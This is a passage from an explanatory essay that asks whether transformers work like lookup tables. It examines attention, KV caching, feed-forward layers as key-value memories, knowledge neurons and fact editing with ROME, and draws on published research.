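If the question comes before the list, moving the queries has almost no effect. The model seems to check each item while processing it and mark the match in that item's vector. Replacing the items' vectors with ones from neutral text, which removes any such mark, cut accuracy to 46%. When the question came last, accuracy was 96% after the same replacement.

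### Selecting, averaging and computing

An attention head selects when it passes on one stored value almost unchanged, and averages when it mixes several. Both operations keep the output within the range of the stored values, and the sine table does both. To compute in a way that a table does not, attention would have to produce something that no weighting of the stored values could give.

By this standard, a filter head mostly selects. Earlier layers had already added information about peaches to the vector at the peach's position in the list, and the head picks out that position. This is similar to a database query that returns every row marked "fruit", which we call retrieval.

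But the prompt didn't label the peach as a fruit. The network had to infer that from the word, and infer from the question that a fruit was wanted. The head's projections then turned both results into vectors whose dot product is high when they match. This comparison is also a simple way of classifying, and Sen Sharma and colleagues used the same dot product, without further training, to sort 238 objects into 16 classes. It seems best to say that an attention layer performs computation when it makes the queries, keys and values, and retrieval, of the kind a sine table allows, when it does the final weighting.

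Of the four features of a lookup table, exact addressing is the one transformers most clearly lack, though some attention heads come close to it. Softmax gives partial weight to partial matches, and a filter head's query can encode a condition taken from a different prompt about different objects.

The entries also aren't independent, because they compete for weight. If one key scores 5 and all the others score 0, that key gets 60% of the weight among 100 positions but only 1.5% among 10,000. Santos and colleagues describe this dilution as a reason to prefer kernels that give distant keys no weight. By contrast, a misprint in the sine table at 31° affects only angles between 30° and 32°, however long the table is.

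Attention partly meets the condition that values be stored in advance. The model computes a list's keys and values before it reaches a later question, and if the question comes first, it may even mark the answer as it processes the list. But it does all of this after it receives the prompt.

This memory grows only with the length of the text, not with the number of questions it can answer, as Blockhead's list does. The same five keys work for queries about the fruit, the vehicle or anything else a query can encode.

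## Answering from the whole conversation each time

All the keys and values that attention searches come from the current text. So in a language model with fixed weights θ, the text so far, w₁ to wₙ, determines the probability of every possible next token:

$$p(w_{n+1})=f_\theta(w_1,w_2,\dots,w_n)$$

Blockhead's reply likewise depends on nothing in its past except the conversation so far. Blockhead's conversation ends after an hour, and a transformer also has a limit on the number of tokens it accepts (1,024 in GPT-2 small). When a conversation exceeds that limit, a program can drop the oldest tokens.

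Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, proves that if the program always picks the most probable token, its output must eventually enter an endless loop. Only finitely many texts fit within the limit, so one must eventually recur, and the same text always leads to the same next token.

### Saving the keys and values

Computing everything afresh for each token would be wasteful. To write 1,000 tokens after a prompt of 1,000, the network would have to process 1,000 positions for the first new token, 1,001 for the second and so on, about 1.5 million in total. Programs avoid this with a KV cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. If the prompt is "Fido is a", it works like this:

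1. The network processes the three tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill. The program saves the keys and values from every attention layer.
2. The final vector at "a" gives the probabilities for the next token, and the program picks "dog".
3. The network processes "dog" alone. In each layer, an attention head adds the key and value for "dog" to the cache and uses the query for "dog" to read all four entries.
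4. The final vector at "dog" gives the next probabilities, and the program repeats step 3 for each new token.

The answer of 1,000 tokens now requires processing 1,999 positions instead of 1.5 million, but the cache takes up more memory as the conversation grows. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes a model whose cache takes up 1.25 GiB at 4,000 tokens and 40 GiB at 128,000. That is roughly 330,000 bytes per token, although three bytes would be enough to identify the token.

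Caching works because adding a token never changes the vectors at earlier positions. The vector for "Fido" that enters the first layer depends only on the word and its position. Attention gives later tokens a weight of exactly zero, and the feed-forward layer doesn't mix positions. "Fido" therefore leaves the first layer with the same vector whether or not "dog" follows, and the same holds for every later layer. Pakniyat uses this argument to prove that caching and full recomputation give identical results. In BERT, attention also includes later words, so a new word can change the vectors at every position.

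The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. One common 16-bit format has no number between 2,048 and 2,050, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Programs with and without a cache add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ slightly. A tiny difference can decide between two almost equally probable tokens, and the texts diverge from there. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three open-weight models with and without a cache on school maths problems. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two texts always differed somewhere, even when the program picked the most probable token every time. In 32-bit arithmetic, no token changed.

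Some services also keep caches between requests, which *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) treats separately as "prompt caching". This may be the part of a chatbot service most like Blockhead's search, because the program finds a stored item by matching the text of the prompt. But the stored item is a set of keys and values, and the network still has to compute the reply from them.

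### What each layer can read

In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes the network as a program that processes one word at a time and has a series of memory blocks, which correspond to the keys and values of successive layers. For each word, the program goes through the blocks once, in order. At each block, it writes an entry for the current word and then reads the entries for that word and all earlier words.

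The first block's entry for "Fido" reflects that word alone, because the program writes it before reading anything. Entries in later blocks can draw on the whole text up to that word. When the program starts on "dog", the last block already contains the most thoroughly processed information about "Fido is a", but the early layers can't use it because each layer can read earlier positions only at its own depth. What layer 40 computes at "Fido" first becomes available to later words in layer 41.

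This restriction makes training much faster, though it seems pointless when the model is writing. During training the whole text is already available, so the network can run the first layer at every position at once, then the second, and so on. If the first layer at "dog" needed the last layer's result at "Fido", it couldn't run until that result was ready. With the restriction, the parallel and word-by-word procedures perform the same computation.

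### Is there anything besides the text?

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that only tokens carry information from one forward pass to the next. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. They grant that real systems use a cache, but point out that it holds nothing the model couldn't recompute from the tokens. The philosopher Jonathan Birch similarly thinks that a chatbot's transcript and unchanging weights are too thin a connection for anyone to persist through the conversation.

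Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply to Birch that attention carries much more than the transcript does. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 stored values of 128 numbers each from the first 100. The amount alone is weak evidence, since the model could recompute all of it. Their better evidence is an experiment in which Claude, asked for a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Researchers found that a feature representing "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude wrote any of the second line. Beckmann and Butlin call this similar to an intention, which attention then carries forward to each new word.

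If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would have to build its own cache from the transcript, and Beckmann and Butlin suggest it might end the line with "habit" instead. So the transcript determines the plan only in combination with the weights. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the same model on another server would rebuild almost exactly the same cache. The two sides agree about what the machine does, but disagree about whether something that can always be recomputed is a state in its own right.

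The cache is a state by the usual definition in the study of dynamical systems. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define a state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine what a system will do without its full history. The cache also affects the output. In their list experiments, Sen Sharma and colleagues redirected a model's choice by swapping two items' keys without changing the text of the list. Still, Levy and colleagues are right that in normal use, rounding aside, the cache contains no information beyond the text and the weights.

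A state of this kind wouldn't distinguish a transformer from Blockhead anyway. In the tree version, Blockhead could keep a marker at its current place instead of starting from the top after every remark. The marker would be a state by the same definition, and if someone removed it, the machine could find its place again by retracing the conversation.

### A turnstile described twice

A simple turnstile shows how little follows from the fact that a machine's output depends on its whole history. It is either locked or unlocked, and it starts locked. Four rules describe everything it does:

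| State | Someone inserts a coin | Someone pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | It unlocks | It blocks the person and stays locked |
| Unlocked | It stays unlocked | It lets the person through and locks |

We can also describe the turnstile without mentioning a state, by listing every possible history with the response to its last input:

| Inputs so far | Response |
|---|---|
| Coin | Unlocks |
| Push | Blocks the person |
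| Coin, coin | Stays unlocked |
| Coin, push | Lets the person through |
| Push, coin | Unlocks |
| Push, push | Blocks the person |

The list continues with eight histories of three inputs, sixteen of four, and so on. Covering every history of up to ten inputs takes 2,046 rows.

Any deterministic system with a fixed starting state can also be described by a list that pairs each possible history of inputs with the latest output. Each input and the current state determine the next state, so the full history of inputs determines the output. Turnstiles, pocket calculators and chess programs all have such a list, and so would an intelligent machine that was deterministic and always started in the same state. The existence of the list doesn't show that the system works by looking things up in it.

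The translation also works in reverse, because we can turn any list of histories into a machine with a state by calling the history so far its state. This is why Levy and colleagues can correctly treat a transformer as a function of the whole text with no memory, while nostalgebraist can correctly treat it as a function of one word with a memory. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes it as a recurrent network, meaning one that updates a state at each step, whose state can grow without limit. So answering from the whole conversation is no evidence that a transformer is a lookup table.

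### What similar histories have in common

The turnstile and its list do produce their responses differently. The histories "coin" and "push, coin" have separate rows in the list but leave the turnstile in the same state. Changing the row for "push, coin, push" affects only that history, while jamming the coin slot affects every history in which a coin would have unlocked the turnstile.

Blockhead is like the list in that its entries for two similar conversations have nothing in common unless the programmers gave them similar replies. A transformer processes every history with the same weights, so adjusting those weights for one conversation can change its responses in many others. Some evidence also suggests that transformers group histories by what they imply. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* reports that transformers trained on next-token prediction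 learn to represent how an observer should update beliefs about the hidden state of the process producing the text as more of it appears. Different histories that support the same beliefs should then lead to similar vectors.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, tested something close to the turnstile. An automaton moves from state to state by a fixed rule as it receives inputs, and the task was to give its state after each input. A transformer could use one layer per input, but 100 inputs would then require 100 layers. Liu and colleagues proved that far fewer are enough for any automaton with finitely many states. Each input acts as a function from old states to new ones. Combining neighbouring functions in pairs gives the effect of two inputs, and repeating this gives the effect of four, then eight, so seven rounds are enough for 100 inputs.

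Some automata have even shorter solutions. The turnstile's state depends only on the last input, since a coin always leaves it unlocked and a push always leaves it locked. The state of a light switch with the inputs "flip" and "do nothing" depends on whether the number of flips is odd. One attention head can compute the proportion of flips by averaging over all the inputs, and a feed-forward layer can use the result to determine whether the number of flips is odd or even.

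To find out whether training discovers such shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. They used at most a million training sequences, but even an automaton with only two possible inputs has about 10^30 sequences of that length. On new sequences, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate for every automaton, although training was unstable and the more complex automata needed more layers. Practically none of the new sequences would have appeared in training, so a list of the training sequences would have been almost useless.

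But networks that had learned shortcuts for the light switch became less accurate when sequences were longer than those in training or had a number of flips that was rare in training. Liu and colleagues suspect that the networks count the flips and then fail on unfamiliar counts. In their theoretical solution, the feed-forward layer has to memorise which counts are odd, which makes it a lookup table. For 100 inputs, the table needs only 101 entries, one for each possible count.

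### Klein's argument from architecture

The philosopher Colin Klein uses these results to explain how transformers handle language. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, begins with the property that makes caching possible, that later tokens never affect earlier positions. He calls it substring invariance. (He thinks it is only approximate in most models, but with scores of minus infinity it is exact, as Pakniyat's proof shows.)

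Klein argues that to process language, people need not just an ordered list but something like a tree, which shows how the words in a sentence belong together. "Fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", and a reader can tell which only from the later words. A person can then go back and attach "fish" to the right part of the tree, but in a transformer the vector at "fish" is the same in both sentences. Klein concludes that transformers have "at most" a linear format and don't process language as people do.

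Klein admits that the argument isn't decisive, because a later position could hold the structure of everything before it. He sees no obvious mechanism for this, but attention seems to provide at least part of one. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, "Michael Jordan plays", attention brings information from "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where a feed-forward layer combines the two names and adds that this person plays basketball. The vector at "giant" could likewise record that "fish" was a noun. So substring invariance limits where a transformer can put a structure, but doesn't show that it has none. Klein archived the paper as a draft that he was "not entirely happy with", though he stood by the general argument.

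Klein proposes that a transformer takes shortcuts to the states of some automaton that could have produced the training text. This is speculative, since Liu and colleagues worked with small automata whose rules they knew. Klein notes that an automaton equivalent to a lookup table could produce texts of limited length, but would be "absurdly large". He thinks the surprising lesson of transformers may be that a much smaller automaton is enough. So although he denies that transformers work as we do, they are still quite unlike Blockhead on his view.

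### Writing the state into the text

A model can also write its state down. If it writes "locked" or "unlocked" after every input to the turnstile, it can work out the next response from the last note, the new input and the four rules, without the whole history. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) describes how a model that reasons in writing can similarly record partial sums or counters and use them as input later. This gets around the restriction that nostalgebraist points out, because a result from the last layer can return to the first layer as a token.

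When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out the intermediate states and made attention favour recent tokens, the networks learned the step-by-step solution and remained accurate on longer sequences.

Writing out its working would not help Blockhead, because its programmers have already chosen the reply to every conversation. The extra text would only lengthen the string it has to match.

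Levy and colleagues warn that a model may not use its notes the way we would read them. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), each from all the earlier ones. The program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would work just as well, but anyone who read the written numbers as the Catalan numbers would get every one wrong.

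### Layers with a state of fixed size

Many recent models, such as Kimi K3, combine attention with recurrent layers, which keep a state of fixed size instead of a key and value for every token. In a simple version, the layer computes its new state from the old state and the current input:

$$h_t=A\,h_{t-1}+B\,x_t$$

The matrices A and B determine how much of the old state remains and what the new input adds. The layer can't access earlier tokens, so it can't recover anything that has dropped out of h. Al Mubasher and Awad report that models made only of such layers do worse than transformers at copying and at retrieving details from long texts. In a hybrid model, the attention layers can still look up individual tokens.

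A hybrid is harder to describe as stateless, because some of its layers work much like the turnstile. If two conversations lead to the same h, such a layer treats them identically from then on, whereas Blockhead always keeps different conversations apart. But the text and the weights still determine the state. *KV-LTM* (2026), a proposal for giving assistants a long-term memory, relies on this. It would save both the text of each session and the model's cached state, including the fixed-size part in hybrids. If the saved state was lost or the model changed, the assistant would reread the original text.

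## Feed-forward layers as stores of keys and values

Unlike attention's keys and values, those of a feed-forward layer are in place before a conversation begins. If a transformer stores ready-made answers anywhere, these layers are the obvious place to look. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, point out that they hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Leaving out constant terms, the layer is

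$$\text{FF}(x)=f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

Here x is the vector at one position. Each row of K is one neuron's key, and the same row of V is that neuron's value. The layer takes the dot product of x with every key, then applies the function f to each result. In the model studied, f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The outputs of f are the neurons' activations. The layer multiplies each value by its neuron's activation and adds up the products.

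### What changes without softmax

If f were softmax, this would be the formula of the 2015 memory network by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, except that the contents would be fixed in training rather than computed from an input story. Geva and colleagues therefore call the two almost identical, though leaving out softmax makes quite a difference.

In the earlier example, the input was (2, 0), the keys were (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), the values were 10, 20 and 40, and attention returned 13.2. A feed-forward layer with the same keys and values and ReLU has activations of 4, 2 and 0, so it outputs 4 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 80, which is twice the largest stored value. Attention also couldn't continue a straight line past its highest stored value, but a single neuron can. With the key 1 and the value 10, it outputs 10, 20 and 30 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and then 40 for the input 4. So a feed-forward layer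 can produce results that no average of table entries would give.

In another way, the feed-forward layer is closer to a table than attention is. Changing the third value altered attention's output, but here it has no effect, because the third neuron's activation is zero. The neurons don't share a fixed amount of weight, so adding a thousand more doesn't reduce the weight on the existing ones, and the layer adds nothing if no key matches.

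A feed-forward layer can even be a plain table. Wang and Sato build one in their idealised transformer by giving each token in the vocabulary its own neuron. The neuron's key is the token's embedding, and its value contains the log probability of each possible next token. If the embeddings are at right angles to one another, each activates only its own neuron. This layer has all four marks of a table, including a size that grows with the vocabulary.

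We can't tell from the formula alone whether training produces anything like a store of keys and values, especially as other kinds of neural layer can be written the same way. To find out, we need to examine the keys and values of a trained model.

### What the neurons respond to

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer, trained on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and ran the model on every opening of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"). For each neuron, they kept the 25 openings that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 openings.

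The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 per neuron on average. Between 65 and 80% of the openings fitted at least one of these patterns. In the first nine layers, most patterns concerned wording. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". From the tenth layer up, more patterns concerned meaning, and a neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

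These keys are much less exact than Blockhead's addresses. For example, a neuron in the fifth layer responded to both "It requires players to press" and "Groening told the press". The evidence covers only each neuron's strongest responses, and only one student judged each neuron.

The researchers then tested whether the values contain suitable continuations. To find each value's top prediction, they multiplied the value by the matrix that produces the model's token scores. They compared the predicted token with the one that came next in the training example that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. After that, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance for a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens.

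A few neurons look like rows of a table. One in the fifteenth layer had a value that favoured "part", and "part" was the next word in 92% of its top 50 openings, such as one ending "owing in large". But more than 96% of neurons failed the test even in the best layers. The test is strict because it requires one exact token, and it may be unfair to the lower layers, which Geva and colleagues think may represent tokens differently from the last layer.

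### Hundreds of entries at once

The strongest evidence against a plain table comes from tests on 4,000 pieces of text outside the training data. A typical text activated 10 to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it.

An example with two neurons and three tokens shows how this can happen:

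| | "cat" | "dog" | "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron's scores | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Second neuron's scores | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The layer favours "dog", although neither neuron does. Blockhead can't combine entries like this, and a reader of the sine table blends only two neighbouring rows, both close to the right answer. In a feed-forward layer, hundreds of neurons with different predictions determine the result together.

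The same figures show that the entries are not independent. If 10 to 50% of neurons are active for a typical text, then the average neuron is active for a similar share of texts. Changing that neuron's value would change the layer's output for all of those texts.

When a neuron's prediction did match its layer's, the predicted token was a very common word like "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the input text had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may "cache" such frequent patterns, so part of the layer could work much like a lookup table while the rest does not.

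The mixing continues from layer to layer. For about a third of the model's predictions, the final token already ranked first after the first few layers. When a later feed-forward layer changed the top-ranked token, the new one was rarely the token that layer scored highest. Usually it was a third token, which ranked first only when the layer's scores were added to those already in the residual stream.

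### Whether single neurons are the entries

If individual neurons are untidy entries, the real entries may be patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers look for these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few "features" from a list of thousands. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these features are easier to understand than the original neurons.

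They used several open-weight models whose neurons they could compare with existing autoencoders. The newer ones have a gated feed-forward layer, in which a second set of input weights rescales each activation, but the output is still a weighted sum of values. These are some of the results for a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Untrained network |
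|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well a written description predicts activity | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| How well activity reveals a property such as sentiment | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Splitting of one simple concept over many features (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| Share of the variation in the original activity reproduced | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 1.000 |

For the first measure, a language model read texts that activated a feature, described the feature, and used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The autoencoder did slightly better than the neurons on the first two measures and worse on the third. It was also better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession (0.170 against 0.041 for the neurons), though Ye and colleagues found those scores unstable. They conclude that autoencoders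 have only a limited advantage.

Neurons in the untrained network scored nearly as well as the trained ones on the first two measures. Good scores on those measures are therefore weak evidence that either method has found the units in which the model stores what it learned.

The last row is more informative about lookup. In a lookup table, the single best match would reproduce the whole answer, but keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token reproduced just 16% of the variation in this layer and 24% in a layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

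One of the researchers also judged 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features, without knowing which were which, from the ten texts that activated each most. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features, whereas Geva's students had found a pattern for every neuron. But the students needed only three similar openings out of 25 to count as a pattern, and they could list several patterns for one neuron, so the two results may differ mainly in how strict the judges were.

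Ye and colleagues also examined a transcoder, which resembles an autoencoder but is trained to imitate the feed-forward layer. Only 5.7% of the layer's 9,216 neurons had a value pointing in nearly the same direction as that of a transcoder feature, and 41% had no counterpart that was even roughly similar. The comparison couldn't show whether the transcoder had split the neurons' computation into simpler parts or learned features that the model doesn't use.

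### Neurons for facts and for grammar

Much of the research on feed-forward memory concerns facts, which researchers write as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) presents a method for finding the neurons responsible for one fact. The method raises a neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal level and adds up the effect on the probability of the right answer.

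This method picked out an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31%. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

A lower probability often leaves the answer unchanged, so the facts may be less like separate entries than they appear. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which editing such neurons produced the desired new answer in only 1.7 to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The overlap may also be more extensive than the average of 1.23 suggests. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some neurons are strongly associated with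 several relations, and that switching off more of a relation's neurons damages more of its facts.

Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't grammatically plural ("scattered rioting" is correct) but often comes before plural nouns. So the neuron seems to reflect which words often occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing the neurons changed the model's choice between a right and a wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases.

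They conclude that the idea of knowledge neurons is "at best, an oversimplification", and that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use instead of knowledge. Whether such patterns can be knowledge depends on what we count as knowledge. For the comparison with a table, it matters more that these neurons raise or lower probabilities while the rest of the network usually determines the answer.

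### Writing a new fact into a layer

Editing gives a more direct test, since anyone who knows how a table works can change an entry. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first tried to find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. The first run is normal, and the researchers save all the internal vectors.
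2. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer, "Seattle".
3. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved vector, to see how much of the answer's probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

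They then developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats a feed-forward layer's second matrix, W, as an associative memory. The key k* is no longer a single neuron's input weights but the activations of all the layer's neurons at the end of the subject's name. The value v* is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. ROME changes the matrix to

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

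Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C describes which keys are common in Wikipedia text and keeps the change small for those keys.

The formula also shows why an edit can affect other facts. Suppose that C has no effect, the edited key is (1, 0), and another fact has the key (0.6, 0.8). The other fact's output then shifts by 60% of the change intended for the edited fact. The shift is zero only if the two keys are at right angles.

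Meng and colleagues tested ROME by editing false statements into models, for example that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the new answer was more probable than the old one after 99.9% of edits, and for 99.1% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. After the Curie edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but its description of another physicist stayed the same.

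### Editing in the wrong place

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly and found that edits did not work best in the layer where causal tracing locates the fact. They should have if the facts were in the layers that ROME edits, as the results above seem to show.

In the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained only another 0.1%. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement in every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Even when the goal was to erase a fact, the tracing result was almost no help in predicting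 whether the edit would succeed.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others add to the residual stream. They still think causal tracing shows where information is during a forward pass, but not where best to change it. Their experiments used short English prompts and two fairly small models. Still, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited place, whereas changing one of Blockhead's replies requires first finding it in the tree.

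More recent work suggests that the old fact usually survives the edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied ROME and MEMIT, a related method that can edit many facts at once. They looked for a single set of weights in an edited layer that, when set to zero, would undo edits to any fact. They trained this "mask" on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others.

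Across three models, setting 4.5 to 15.3% of the layer's weights to zero made the original answer more probable than the new one again in 68 to 82% of the unseen edits. This mask didn't restore any of the original weights, so the information behind the old answers must have survived elsewhere. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask during editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98 to 38%.

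In GPT-2 XL, the right answer had an average probability of 0.045 before editing. After editing with ROME, the new answer had an average probability of 0.87. Holmov and colleagues argue that an edit adds an abnormally strong signal, which outweighs the old fact in later attention layers. The test edits involved the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask might not work as well for other kinds of fact. But these methods often seem to override an entry with a stronger signal instead of replacing it.

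### What happens to the other facts

Suppose someone changes one reply in Blockhead's tree so that Aunt Bubbles now says she grew up in Rome. Her other replies stay the same, so in other conversations she still names her old home town and describes its streets. Editing one entry in a table leaves unrelated entries intact, but it also fails to update the entries that should change with it. Ideally, a person who learned a new fact would keep all unrelated beliefs and revise those that depended on the old one.

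Edited transformers sometimes behave like the table. Niu and colleagues describe an edit that changed the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL. Given "Rome is the capital of", the model still continued with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had also noted that their editing method, ROME, works in only one direction, so a fact and its reverse need separate edits. We would expect such failures from separate entries in a table, although Niu and colleagues count them against the idea that the layers store knowledge.

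Edited models sometimes get other consequences of an edit right. If an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should place that person's university in Boston instead of Dublin. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which edits passed such tests about 50% of the time, compared with 90% for simple rewordings. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named these consequences "ripple effects" and introduced a set of tests for them called RippleEdits. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that methods such as ROME score below 50% on average on ripple-effect tests, though larger models did better.

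In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used RippleEdits to measure the wanted and unwanted effects of five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did. But the model lost the right answer for 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same, such as an athlete's nationality after an edit to the athlete's team.

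The first figure may be too generous, because the main experiments gave the editing methods related facts to change along with the requested one. The second is far worse than the small loss that Meng and colleagues found. One reason may be that Meng and colleagues compared the probabilities of only two answers for similar subjects, whereas Huang and colleagues checked whether the model still gave the right answer, including for other facts about the same subject.

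The damage was more frequent when a fact's key was close to the edited one, as we would expect from the calculation with 60% of the change. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't vary the distance. They also propose a method that plans the changes to related facts together and limits changes that might affect facts it should preserve. On one measure of preservation, it scored 72.4% with Llama 3 8B, while the best earlier method scored 58.7%. The entries can therefore be partly separated, but nobody has yet separated them completely.

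Edits can also affect facts on different topics. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, give the example of a political edit that alters an answer about music. Before editing, they recorded the model's internal vector for each fact at the end of the subject's name. They then measured how much editing one fact shifted the model's output for another. The shift tended to be larger when the two facts' vectors were more similar, with rank correlations from 0.70 to 0.92 across three models and five editing methods.

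The 1,000 pairs of facts for each model were chosen to cover a wide range of shifts, so the correlation might be weaker in a random sample. A shift in the scores also doesn't always change the answer. Even so, the risk to a fact seems to depend on how similarly the model represents it and the other fact in the pair, whether or not their topics are related.

All these edits are artificial, and ordinary training may store facts in ways that ROME can't imitate. One can also state the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Attention can then combine it with whatever else the question requires. On RippleEdits, a simple method of this kind did better than changing the weights.

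## Why any neural layer can be written as a key-value memory

Geva and colleagues could write the feed-forward layer as keys and values before they had examined a single neuron, because the formula follows from matrix multiplication alone. If kᵢ and vᵢ are the ith neuron's key and value, then

$$f(xK^{\top})\,V=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Any layer with two matrices can be written as a key-value memory, whatever it has learned. This includes a layer in an image classifier and a layer with random weights that has never processed any data.

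*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) points out that a layer with only one matrix can also be a key-value memory, usually in more than one way. Take a layer that copies two numbers. We could use (1, 0) and (0, 1) as both the keys and the values. We could also use the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) with the values (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). For the input (3, 1), the matches with this second set of keys are 4 and 2, so the output is 4 × (0.5, 0.5) + 2 × (0.5, −0.5) = (3, 1). Nothing in the layer makes either set its real entries. When there is a non-linear step between two matrices, the neurons are a natural choice of entries, but they may still not resemble the rows of a table.

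### Two networks for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A lookup table for it has four rows, but a network can compute it with two neurons:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

As a memory, this network has two identical keys, (1, 1), because both neurons add up the inputs. The neurons differ in their thresholds (0 and 1) and their values (1 and −2).

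| Input | First neuron adds | Second neuron adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |

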